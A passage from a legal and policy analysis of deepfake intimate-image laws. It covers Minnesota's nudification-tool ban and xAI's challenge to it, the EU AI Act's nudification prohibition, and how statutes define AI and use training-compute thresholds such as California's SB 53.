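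Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the government's argument might succeed if technology made real offenders impossible to convict. Image generators have made that concern much more realistic than it was in 2002. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have kept the ban on computer-generated children by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

Congress adopted a similar phrase the next year in the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "is indistinguishable from" and limited that part of the definition to digital and computer-generated images. An image qualifies if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor, but the definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The Act also gave defendants a defence if they could show that nobody had used a real child to make the image.

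This history probably explains why the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Texas's 2025 law use "indistinguishable", while English legislation uses "appears to be a photograph". American drafters had seen the Supreme Court reject one phrase and Congress replace it with another. Colorado's Senate apparently had the same limits in mind when it proposed to cover composites of unidentifiable children only if they were obscene.

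But the drafters of deepfake laws may have drawn too broad a lesson from the 2002 case. "Appears to be" failed largely because the law did not require a real victim, and a stricter standard of realism would not have fixed that. Deepfake laws already require an identifiable person. The challengers did not contest the 1996 Act's separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children, and Kennedy observed that such pictures affect the interests of real children. A law on adults could probably use "appears to show" if it also required an identifiable person and a lack of consent, although no Supreme Court decision guarantees that such a law would be upheld.

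The 2003 definition also makes "indistinguishable" less helpful to prosecutors than it sounds. The definition depends on what an ordinary viewer "would conclude", which is close to the test of belief that causes problems in California. A defendant charged under a deepfake law could cite it to argue that nobody would have thought the picture was real.

### Does the privacy reasoning cover a fabricated image?

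Much of the reasoning about harm in the five state rulings applies to synthetic images, though none of the cases involved one. The courts found that victims suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, that strangers harass them, and that employers may reject them after searching for their names and finding the pictures. A convincing fake can cause the same harms. The courts also reasoned that speech on purely private matters gets less protection, and a fake nude of a classmate adds no more to public debate than a real one.

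The comparison with medical records does not apply to fakes, because a fake discloses no private fact. A legislature that drops the private-source requirement also loses a limit that helped the older laws survive free-speech review. It then needs to identify a different interest that the law protects, and there are three it could use.

Privacy could be defined more broadly to include control over how others portray one's body. This idea appears in an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that helped create American privacy law and that the courts in Vermont and Illinois both relied on. In a passage that Robinson quoted, Warren and Brandeis objected to portraying a woman through "graphic descriptions colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination". They therefore treated invented portrayals as a privacy problem. But the passage is about written descriptions, so a law that followed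 it literally would be broad enough to restrict fiction.

McGlynn and Toparlak emphasise dignity or sexual autonomy, which describes the wrong better because it explains why a woman can object to a fake that everyone knows is fake. But American courts are wary of restricting speech on the ground that it is degrading. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which the minister Jerry Falwell supposedly recalled having sex with his mother. Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress because he was a public figure and no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact. The case concerned written satire of a public figure, so a court could distinguish a photorealistic nude of a private person, but it would find a crude sexual collage of a senator harder to distinguish.

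Defamation and false light are the most familiar legal basis. Defamation protects reputation from false statements of fact, while false light covers highly offensive false impressions of a person. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), which Robinson discussed, a magazine wrongly presented a play about a family held hostage as one family's real experience. The Supreme Court held that a publisher is liable for a false report on a subject of public interest only if it knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The maker of a fake nude easily meets that test, but someone who forwards it may believe it is real.

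A false-light theory requires that viewers could be misled, so a clear label would often be a good defence. A statute based on false light would require a convincing fake and excuse labelled ones, as Louisiana's does, while one based on autonomy could rule out disclaimers as a defence, as Florida's and Texas's do. If a legislature justifies a law by deception but punishes people who deceived nobody, a court may find that the law restricts more speech than its stated purpose requires. Drafters who want to cover labelled fakes should therefore state an interest in preventing sexual exploitation as well as deception.

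Cases about children give some evidence of how courts might respond. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had put his underage half-sister's face on an adult woman's body in a sexual picture and sent the girl the picture. A federal appeals court held that the picture did not fall into a category of unprotected speech, because no child had taken part in the scene, but it upheld the law under strict scrutiny because of the harm to the identifiable girl. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), a man possessed similar composites but had not distributed them. New Hampshire's supreme court held that the state could not punish mere possession, because it caused the girls no demonstrable harm.

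Other federal appeals courts have given altered pictures of real children even less protection than *Anderson* did, so *Zidel* is not the usual view. But its distinction matters more for adults, whom the government has less power to protect. An American law against sharing synthetic nudes of adults has a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny. A ban on making them in private, like England's, would be much more likely to fail, and a ban on viewing them, like South Korea's, would probably fail.

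### Election deepfakes

Laws on election deepfakes have fared worse in court, although they often use similar definitions. In 2024 California prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October and struck it down in August 2025. He thought the law covered a great deal of parody and political criticism, and that candidates could answer false content with their own speech.

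Minnesota's election law did better at first, for reasons that had little to do with its wording. Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal judge to suspend it, and in January 2025 the judge refused. The law probably did not apply to Kohls because he labelled his videos as parody, and the legislator had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Laws against election deepfakes and laws against intimate deepfakes differ mostly in the speech they restrict. Election deepfakes are political speech, which courts protect most strongly, and a candidate who exposes a fake may repair much of the damage. But a woman who proves that a nude picture of her is fake has still had strangers look at it. A precise technical definition of a deepfake is therefore not enough to make a law constitutional, and a court may uphold the same definition in one statute and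 reject it in another.

Sexual fakes of politicians are the hard case because some may be political expression. Under Indiana's constitution, Massa explained, expression is political if its point is to comment on government action. Most of these fakes would fail that test, but a satirist might use one to attack a vote on abortion or a corrupt relationship with a donor. A legislature could try to exclude such images by narrowing its definition of an image, but that would also exclude many fakes of private people. An exception for matters of public concern, like Vermont's, addresses satire directly and applies regardless of the software used.

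## Defining the tool: bans on nudification software

An American state that punished people for making synthetic nudes in private would probably lose in court. Minnesota's House File 1606, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026, instead forbids companies to offer tools that make such images and does not punish the people who use them. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls it the first outright ban in the country, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools.

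Targeting suppliers is appealing in practice because police cannot investigate every user of nudification software, and there are far fewer suppliers. Jessica Guistolise told a House committee, according to the Minnesota Attorney General, that a man she had trusted for more than twenty years used a photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornography of her. He did the same to over 80 other women. RAINN told the committee that sixteen nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

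A law that bans nudification tools must define them, which is difficult because the same image generator can restore a family photograph and undress the people in it.

### Who is liable in Minnesota

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, software, program or other service from allowing a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. The text never mentions artificial intelligence, so a company can't avoid the ban by arguing that its program is not AI.

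The bill's chief author, Representative Jessica Hanson, complained that nearly every app store carried these apps. But the main prohibition may not cover app stores, because a customer uses the store to get the app and then uses the app to nudify.

A separate rule bans anyone from advertising or promoting a service that does what the main prohibition forbids. A store that features a nudification app could break this rule. Read literally, the rule could also cover a company that advertises a general chatbot's colouring pages, if users can also make the chatbot undress people. A court would probably confine the rule to advertisements for nudification, but the legislature could have written that limit into the statute.

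### The two parts of "nudify"

Minnesota's definition has two conditions. First, the process must alter or generate an image to "depict" an intimate part not shown in an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable individual. Second, the result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), the Senate companion bill as introduced, joined the two conditions with "or", so meeting either one would have been enough. The first would have covered a tool that drew a crude nude body on a photograph of nobody in particular, and the second would have covered an ordinary camera app, because an authentic nude is realistic enough to convince anyone. A committee draft, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF1119* (2025), changed "or" to "and".

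The first condition still depends on an original picture, so it raises the same problem as the Iowa and Virginia offences when a user types in a celebrity's name and uploads nothing. The word "generated" suggests that the law covers the resulting image, but there is no obvious original to compare it with. The state could argue that some unaltered, clothed picture of the celebrity must exist somewhere. That reading is possible but odd, because the tool may never have processed that picture.

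The second condition, like California's, depends on what a viewer would believe. A website could try to evade it by stamping "AI-generated" across every nude it produces and arguing that no reasonable person would think the body was the victim's. Florida and Texas rule out that defence for people who share images, but HF 1606 doesn't mention labels.

### A definition borrowed from another statute

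HF 1606 takes its definition of "intimate part" from section 609.341, which supplies definitions for the state's sexual-contact offences. That section of the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being".

That list makes sense in a law about touching, because a stranger who puts his hand on someone's inner thigh has done something seriously wrong, whatever the person is wearing. But people in running shorts may show their inner thighs in public, and "breast of a human being" could include a man's bare chest.

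The list also doesn't specify whether the part must be bare, a detail that a law about touching has little need to include. If a clothed breast counts as "depicted" under HF 1606, then a photograph of a clothed woman already depicts it, and software that removes her blouse shows nothing new. The law would then miss the case the legislature meant to cover, so a court will almost certainly read "depict" to mean "show uncovered". The original bill avoided this problem by referring to an image altered "to reveal" an intimate part, but the committee draft replaced "reveal" with "depict" and switched to the sexual-contact list at the same time.

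As introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025) also used a different list of intimate parts. It referred to section 604.32, which xAI described as narrower. Minnesota's criminal law on deepfakes gives an idea of that alternative, defining intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus or a partially or fully exposed nipple.

The state's law on nudification tools therefore covers more images than its deepfake offence does. If a chatbot realistically changes a man's trousers into swimming shorts, the company may owe a civil penalty, but the user could probably share the result without committing the offence.

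The broader list also has the advantage of covering many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026. Most of those pictures fell outside lists limited to genitals and nipples, but many would show an inner thigh or part of a breast. The committee draft predates the pictures by almost a year, so this advantage was probably luck.

Borrowing a definition also ties two laws together. If legislators add a body part to the list because of a groping case, they will also change the software law, perhaps without noticing. Court rulings on the borrowed words may carry over too. The state's lawyers acknowledged some uncertainty about those words when they suggested that the federal court could ask Minnesota's supreme court what "intimate part" means.

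Other bills may borrow the definition of "nudify." Minnesota's *HF 5114*, introduced in May 2026, would make nudifying an image a crime and repeats much of HF 1606's wording. Because the bill would penalize users, courts would strictly construe language that began in a commercial statute.

### Penalties without fault

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If a company's tool nudifies a thousand pictures, the company could face up to $500 million in penalties. The original bill set $500,000 as the minimum. Making it the maximum was an important improvement because a court can now impose a small penalty on a company that made a real effort.

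The person shown can also sue, even if nobody has published the picture. She can bring the case in her own county and seek up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order.

The statute does not require the state to prove any mental element, such as knowledge or intent, though a company might argue, without explicit support in the text, that nobody "allows" what they don't know about. There is no exception for cases where the person depicted consents to the alteration. There is also no safe harbour for companies that take certain precautions, so a company that blocks almost every attempt still breaks the law each time one succeeds.

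### The exemption for skill

HF 1606 has only one express exemption, for any service that "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify an image or video". Technical skill means a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by "a human creator". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's first brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), explains that the law therefore targets tools that automate the creation of images.

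Minnesota distinguishes a nudification tool from a photo editor by how much the user has to do. The company's purpose is irrelevant, and its advertising matters only under the separate advertising rule.

The exemption is sensible because automation made the abuse so easy. But it relies on a technical proxy, and it will cover fewer products as software gets easier to use. The state's lawyers give Photoshop as an example of a permitted tool. Photo editors can now fill in part of a picture from a typed request, and a program that does this may no longer "require" skill.

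Some dangerous tools may stay exempt. A downloadable model that only a programmer can install arguably requires technical skill, even if it can then nudify a picture at the press of a button. The state would reply that the user needs the skill to install the model, not to nudify the picture. A supplier could also add a few fiddly steps and claim that they require artistic judgment.

### Four months in court

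xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, which the federal district court refused on 31 July. On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit.

The refusals are weak evidence of whether the law is constitutional. The judge thought that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner, and found that the public interest "steeply" favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

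xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, paused enforcement while it considers the appeal. CBS Minnesota reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally weigh the challenger's chance of success before they grant such an order, so the appeal judges may have thought xAI had a serious case. Nobody outside the court can tell which argument impressed them, and no court has yet ruled on the merits. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the order may not prevent victims from bringing their own suits.

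### Is a ban on a tool a ban on speech?

xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, and so must survive strict scrutiny. The state replies that the law regulates what a product can do. It points out that xAI itself calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and a "product", and says that users create the pictures. On this view the users may have a right of free speech at stake, but the company has none.

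Minnesota relies heavily on *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on tools for breaking the digital locks on films and music. The court compared selling such a tool to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. The comparison is imperfect because a lock pick only gives access to books others wrote, whereas an image generator produces the picture. The state is right that a law can regulate a product's functions, but it defined this function by its output, so nobody can decide whether Grok Imagine has "nudified" a photograph without looking at what the new picture shows.

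The state's position could also hurt it later, because HF 1606 leaves websites' Section 230 protection intact. If Grok's pictures are the users' creations, as the state contends, a company has a better argument that Section 230 protects it. A state that wants to hold the company responsible would do better to describe the pictures as partly the company's own.

xAI also claims to speak for its users, as the overbreadth doctrine sometimes permits. The state objects that xAI bans its users from nudifying real people and has even sued some of them, so their interests conflict. That is true of users who want to undress a classmate. It is much less true of someone who wants a shirtless caricature of a politician, and those are the users on whose behalf xAI complains.

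### Swimmers, politicians and consenting adults

xAI's best argument on breadth comes from the borrowed definition. It says the law covers pictures that "do not arguably contain any nudity". The state answers with a competitive swimmer. A man who poses in a Speedo has chosen to appear that way, while a man photographed in a suit has not, and software that puts him in a Speedo takes the choice away from him.

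This account of the harm is coherent and close to the autonomy theory that McGlynn and Toparlak defend. But in giving it, the state's lawyers concede xAI's point about scope. They accept that the law covers the man in the edited Speedo, so they have to justify restricting the kind of picture found in ordinary holiday albums.

The law has no exceptions for images with political, artistic, scientific or medical value. The state says that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because a reasonable person would not believe a parody. But it also says that someone who wants to show a male politician as a shirtless strongman can make the picture in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if the law did exempt satire.

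The first answer also misstates the test, which is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they believe the scene. Viewers might know that a senator never wrestled a bear and still believe that the chest shown is his.

xAI complains too that the law bans images to which the person shown has agreed. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one. It adds an analogy from *Green*, where the court said that a teacher barred from extracting a film clip with unlocking software could fast-forward the DVD instead. Usually that is a fair answer. But an actress may agree to a digital nude precisely because she does not want to undress in front of a camera crew. The skill exemption would probably protect a visual-effects artist who did the work by hand, but not a studio that used an automated tool.

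The parties also dispute when the harm occurs. xAI argues that the state has a different and presumably weaker interest in pictures that nobody shares. The state replies that Grok shares every picture with the user who asked for it, and that the injury to the victim's dignity happens at that moment. By that reasoning the company is the first distributor, an argument that is more persuasive for a hosted chatbot than for software running on someone's own computer.

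### Strict liability and the alternatives

xAI argues that a "strict-liability regime" will deter even AI companies that prohibit nudification and enforce their rules. The state responds with xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests had followed its reports of abuse. The state concludes that xAI knows how to find illegal uses but has failed to stop them.

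Those figures would be strong evidence of what xAI knew under a statute that required knowledge, but they don't show why Minnesota needs a statute without that requirement. Without it, a start-up with no idea that its photo app could undress people faces the same liability as xAI.

xAI says that existing laws, including the state's deepfake offence and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, already deal with the problem at less cost to speech. The state answers that these laws help only after someone has made the picture, and usually after someone else has found it. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The lawyers compare reliance on such laws to putting out buckets when one could fix the leak.

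The state has the stronger argument on prevention, but it compared HF 1606 only with the laws xAI had named. A court applying strict scrutiny may also consider a narrower ban, such as the same statute with an exception for consent and a shorter list of body parts. That version would stop nearly all the images the witnesses described.

The state's safest argument is procedural. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so the company must show that the law's unlawful applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. xAI gave examples but no figures on how often people use Grok Imagine to make otherwise lawful pictures that the law would forbid. Only xAI has that data, so the omission counts against it.

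### What the copyright cases did differently

Several precedents the state cites involved laws with a test that HF 1606 lacks. The copyright statute in *Green* bans supplying a lock-breaking tool if its maker designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for breaking locks. One of the state's cases on drug paraphernalia concerned advertisements for objects "designed or intended" for drug use.

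The state also quotes *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a Supreme Court decision about file-sharing software, on how hard it is to sue every individual infringer. But the Court based liability on the companies' intent to promote infringement, and it left in place an earlier rule protecting sellers of products with substantial lawful uses, such as video recorders.

Any of these tests would easily cover a website that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN quoted to the legislature, but none would clearly cover a general chatbot whose owner forbids nudification in its terms of service. Minnesota may have avoided them for that reason, since Grok, a general product, had produced sexualised pictures on an enormous scale. The drawback is that Minnesota's law does not distinguish between the two kinds of supplier.

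### The European ban

The European Union added its ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the targets as AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content, "including 'nudification' apps", so the ban is not confined to dedicated products.

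The AI Act's new point (ba), quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates" realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The prohibition applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A separate point covers sexual material involving children. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

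The EU text differs from Minnesota's HF 1606 in two ways. It covers cloned voices, while HF 1606 is limited to images and videos, and it makes the ban depend on consent. The consent rule protects the actress and her studio, but the provider of a public chatbot cannot easily check whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed. Most providers will probably find it simpler to block such requests altogether.

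The phrase "an AI system that generates" is less clear. It could mean a system built to generate such material, one capable of it, or one that has done so at least once. On the last reading, almost every powerful image generator would be illegal.

The negotiators agreed on a more careful scheme in May. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to systems placed on the market with the purpose of creating such content and to systems placed there without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. It also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) likewise reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection.

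The purpose test applies to dedicated nudification apps, so a company that builds one can't escape liability by adding a content filter. General models fall under the safeguards test, which doesn't make a company liable merely because one user defeated its filter.

| What matters | Minnesota HF 1606 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's purpose | No | Yes, for dedicated tools |
| The tool's design | Exempt if nudifying requires the user's skill | Relevant to the safeguards |
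| Marketing | Separate ban on advertising | Likely evidence of purpose |
| The supplier's knowledge | No | Not mentioned in point (ba) |
| Reasonable safeguards | No defence | Yes, for general systems |
| Consent of the person shown | No exception | Yes, if explicit |

In European Parliament's *AI Act*, which announced the vote, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". On 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the problem is likely to last. Dedicated sites are the easiest products to define but often the hardest to reach, because their owners may be anonymous or abroad. A fine based on turnover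 worries these owners much less than it worries a large company with a general model.

### What each standard asks of a company

Suppose users ask a company's image generator to undress real people a million times in a year, and its filters block all but a hundred of those requests. The company could owe up to $50 million in penalties in Minnesota, plus damages, but in the EU it would have a good argument that it had complied with the law.

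Strict liability has merits here. The company designed the system and can test it, while the victim knows nothing about its filters and would struggle to prove that they were inadequate. A company that pays for every failure also has a reason to keep improving its filters after it meets the industry's usual standard. xAI told the court that it can switch off the relevant image-editing feature selectively, so complying may not be very expensive.

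However, switching off a feature does not guarantee that no user will get round the block, as the leotard pictures showed after X restricted Grok in January. A company that faces a $500,000 penalty for each failure will also refuse many lawful requests, such as those for swimwear catalogues and classical nudes, because it loses almost nothing by wrongly refusing a customer. American courts worry about this effect on lawful speech.

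A safeguards standard also adapts better to new models, because the meaning of "reasonable" measures can change without an amendment. In 2026 they may be filters on prompts and outputs, and in 2030 they may be something nobody has invented yet. As with other performance standards, the weakness is that a small developer can't easily tell how much testing is enough. Regulators can reduce that uncertainty with guidance, but they also have to judge technical evidence that comes mostly from the companies they regulate.

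Both standards are hard to apply to downloadable models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can run it on their own computers and remove its filters. In Minnesota, the developer might argue that it no longer "controls" the software, and the state would answer that it still "allowed" the download. In the EU, the dispute would be over whether safeguards that users can remove were ever adequate. If regulators decide they were not, the safeguards standard will be nearly as strict for these developers as Minnesota's law.

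## Defining AI in statute: lists of techniques, compute thresholds and powers to amend them

Minnesota's law never mentions artificial intelligence, but the EU's nudification ban applies only to an "AI system", so its reach depends on a definition that EU legislators completely rewrote between 2021 and 2024. They started with a list of techniques, which shared some weaknesses with Colorado's list of media.

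### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, including deep learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules collected from specialists. It also listed "statistical approaches", along with search and optimisation methods.

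This definition depended on how a program was built, so the law might have covered only one of two programs that rejected the same loan applicants. In practice, the list was so broad that few useful programs would have fallen outside it. It included statistical approaches, which even a spreadsheet uses when it forecasts next year's sales from past figures. The proposal also let the Commission add techniques to the annex without new legislation, which suggests that the drafters worried more about leaving something out than about covering too much.

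The 2024 Act has no such list. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a program that never changes after release can still qualify. Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends mostly on whether it "infers". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, adds that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

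"Infers" still describes how a system works, but it is general enough that a new technique will probably qualify. It also leaves unclear whether simple software is covered, since a lawyer could argue that the sales spreadsheet infers when it works out a trend from data. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that put basic data processing and simple prediction outside the definition. It can revise guidelines more easily than an annex, but they don't bind a court, so a company that relies on them takes a risk.

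The 2021 list would have covered ChatGPT, which is a product of deep learning, but ChatGPT exposed a gap in the duties, which depended on a system's intended use. Legislators filled the gap with a separate definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Because this definition describes what a model can do, it should still apply if engineers change how they build models, but it doesn't specify how much generality is significant. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission partly addressed this with a technical proxy, treating the use of more than 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video.

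### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate it, manage its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

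California set its threshold ten times higher. Its 2025 law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, used the same number but also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

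For a standard language model, engineers estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the model takes about four more per parameter.

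The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half of California's. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the parameters in use.

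The formula covers pretraining, the initial training, but developers now do a great deal of training afterwards. California's definition also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 8 × 10^25, so the model is below the threshold. If the company later uses another 3 × 10^25 to train the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model.

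A start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not take on a frontier developer's duties, because the definition of "frontier developer" covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Without this careful drafting, thousands of small companies that adapt open models could have become frontier developers by accident.

The definition is less clear about distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may need very little training, and California's text does not mention the computing used to train the larger model or to produce its examples. A recital in the EU Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. New York's 2025 bill explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

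### Why legislators chose compute

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, and models that used more compute were reliably more capable, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A compute threshold also has several practical advantages that SB 53 lists as criteria for any future definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

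A test of what a finished model can do fails the first of these criteria, because nobody knows the result until after training. But a company has to plan and pay for compute in advance, so governments can attach many kinds of rules to it. Barnett (2025) mentions proposals that range from reporting large training runs to banning them.

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. It was well above the training compute of almost every model at the time, so governments could use it to write rules for the next models without burdening existing ones. The threshold does not mark the point at which any known danger begins.

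### Frontier models below the threshold

Three years later, that reasoning had become doubtful. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reported on the forum LessWrong by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Counting later training, as California does, therefore does not bring these models over its threshold.

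Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and another contributor to the forum thread guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic but misses much of what it sells.

*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, warned of the opposite problem, "scope creep", in which cheaper computing would let more and more developers cross a fixed line. Both problems can occur at once, since a company can use 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model while a better-run laboratory trains a stronger one with half as many.

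Compute thresholds go out of date mainly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about fifteen months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times a year, at which the same drop would take seven to ten months. Its estimate tracks the model that used the least compute to reach each level of capability. This method suits a regulator concerned about who else will soon have a dangerous capability, but it makes the estimate sensitive to a few unusually efficient models.

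In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, saying that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

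That finding also exposes a problem with the word "frontier". The term is relative, so it keeps up with technology without amendment, but a model can stay dangerous after newer ones overtake it. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier and many more people can run it.

### Would a lower number help?

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

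Kaplan's disclosure weakens the second point. Most of the year's Claude models would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, and far below one of 10^27. But Sacks is right about the direction of costs. An Nvidia H100 chip in ordinary use performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, a lot for most businesses but not for a well-funded start-up.

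Lowering the compute threshold also helps only briefly. At Epoch AI's rate, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets fifteen months of algorithmic progress, and legislatures often take longer than that to pass a bill.

### Which duties would still apply

A company can fall within SB 53 because of one model and then release others that are below the threshold. The table's example is a company with revenue of several billion dollars that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and now releases a separate model that took 5 × 10^25 operations.

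| Duty | What triggers it | Does it apply to the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: evaluate the model and manage systemic risk | A model above 10^25, or designation | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California: publish a transparency report | Release of a frontier model | No |
| California: publish and follow a risk framework | A large developer's frontier models | No |
| California: send the state summaries of risk from internal use | A large developer's frontier models | No |
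| California: report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a frontier model | No |
| California: protect whistleblowers | The activities of a frontier developer | Probably |

None of the Californian duties apply to a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, however much money it makes. The $500 million revenue test only divides frontier developers into two groups. Those above it must publish a risk framework. They must also report to the state on catastrophic risk, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Those below it must produce a shorter transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Because revenue doesn't measure the ability to cause harm, the group with lighter duties could include a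 laboratory with billions in investment and a very powerful model but nothing yet to sell.

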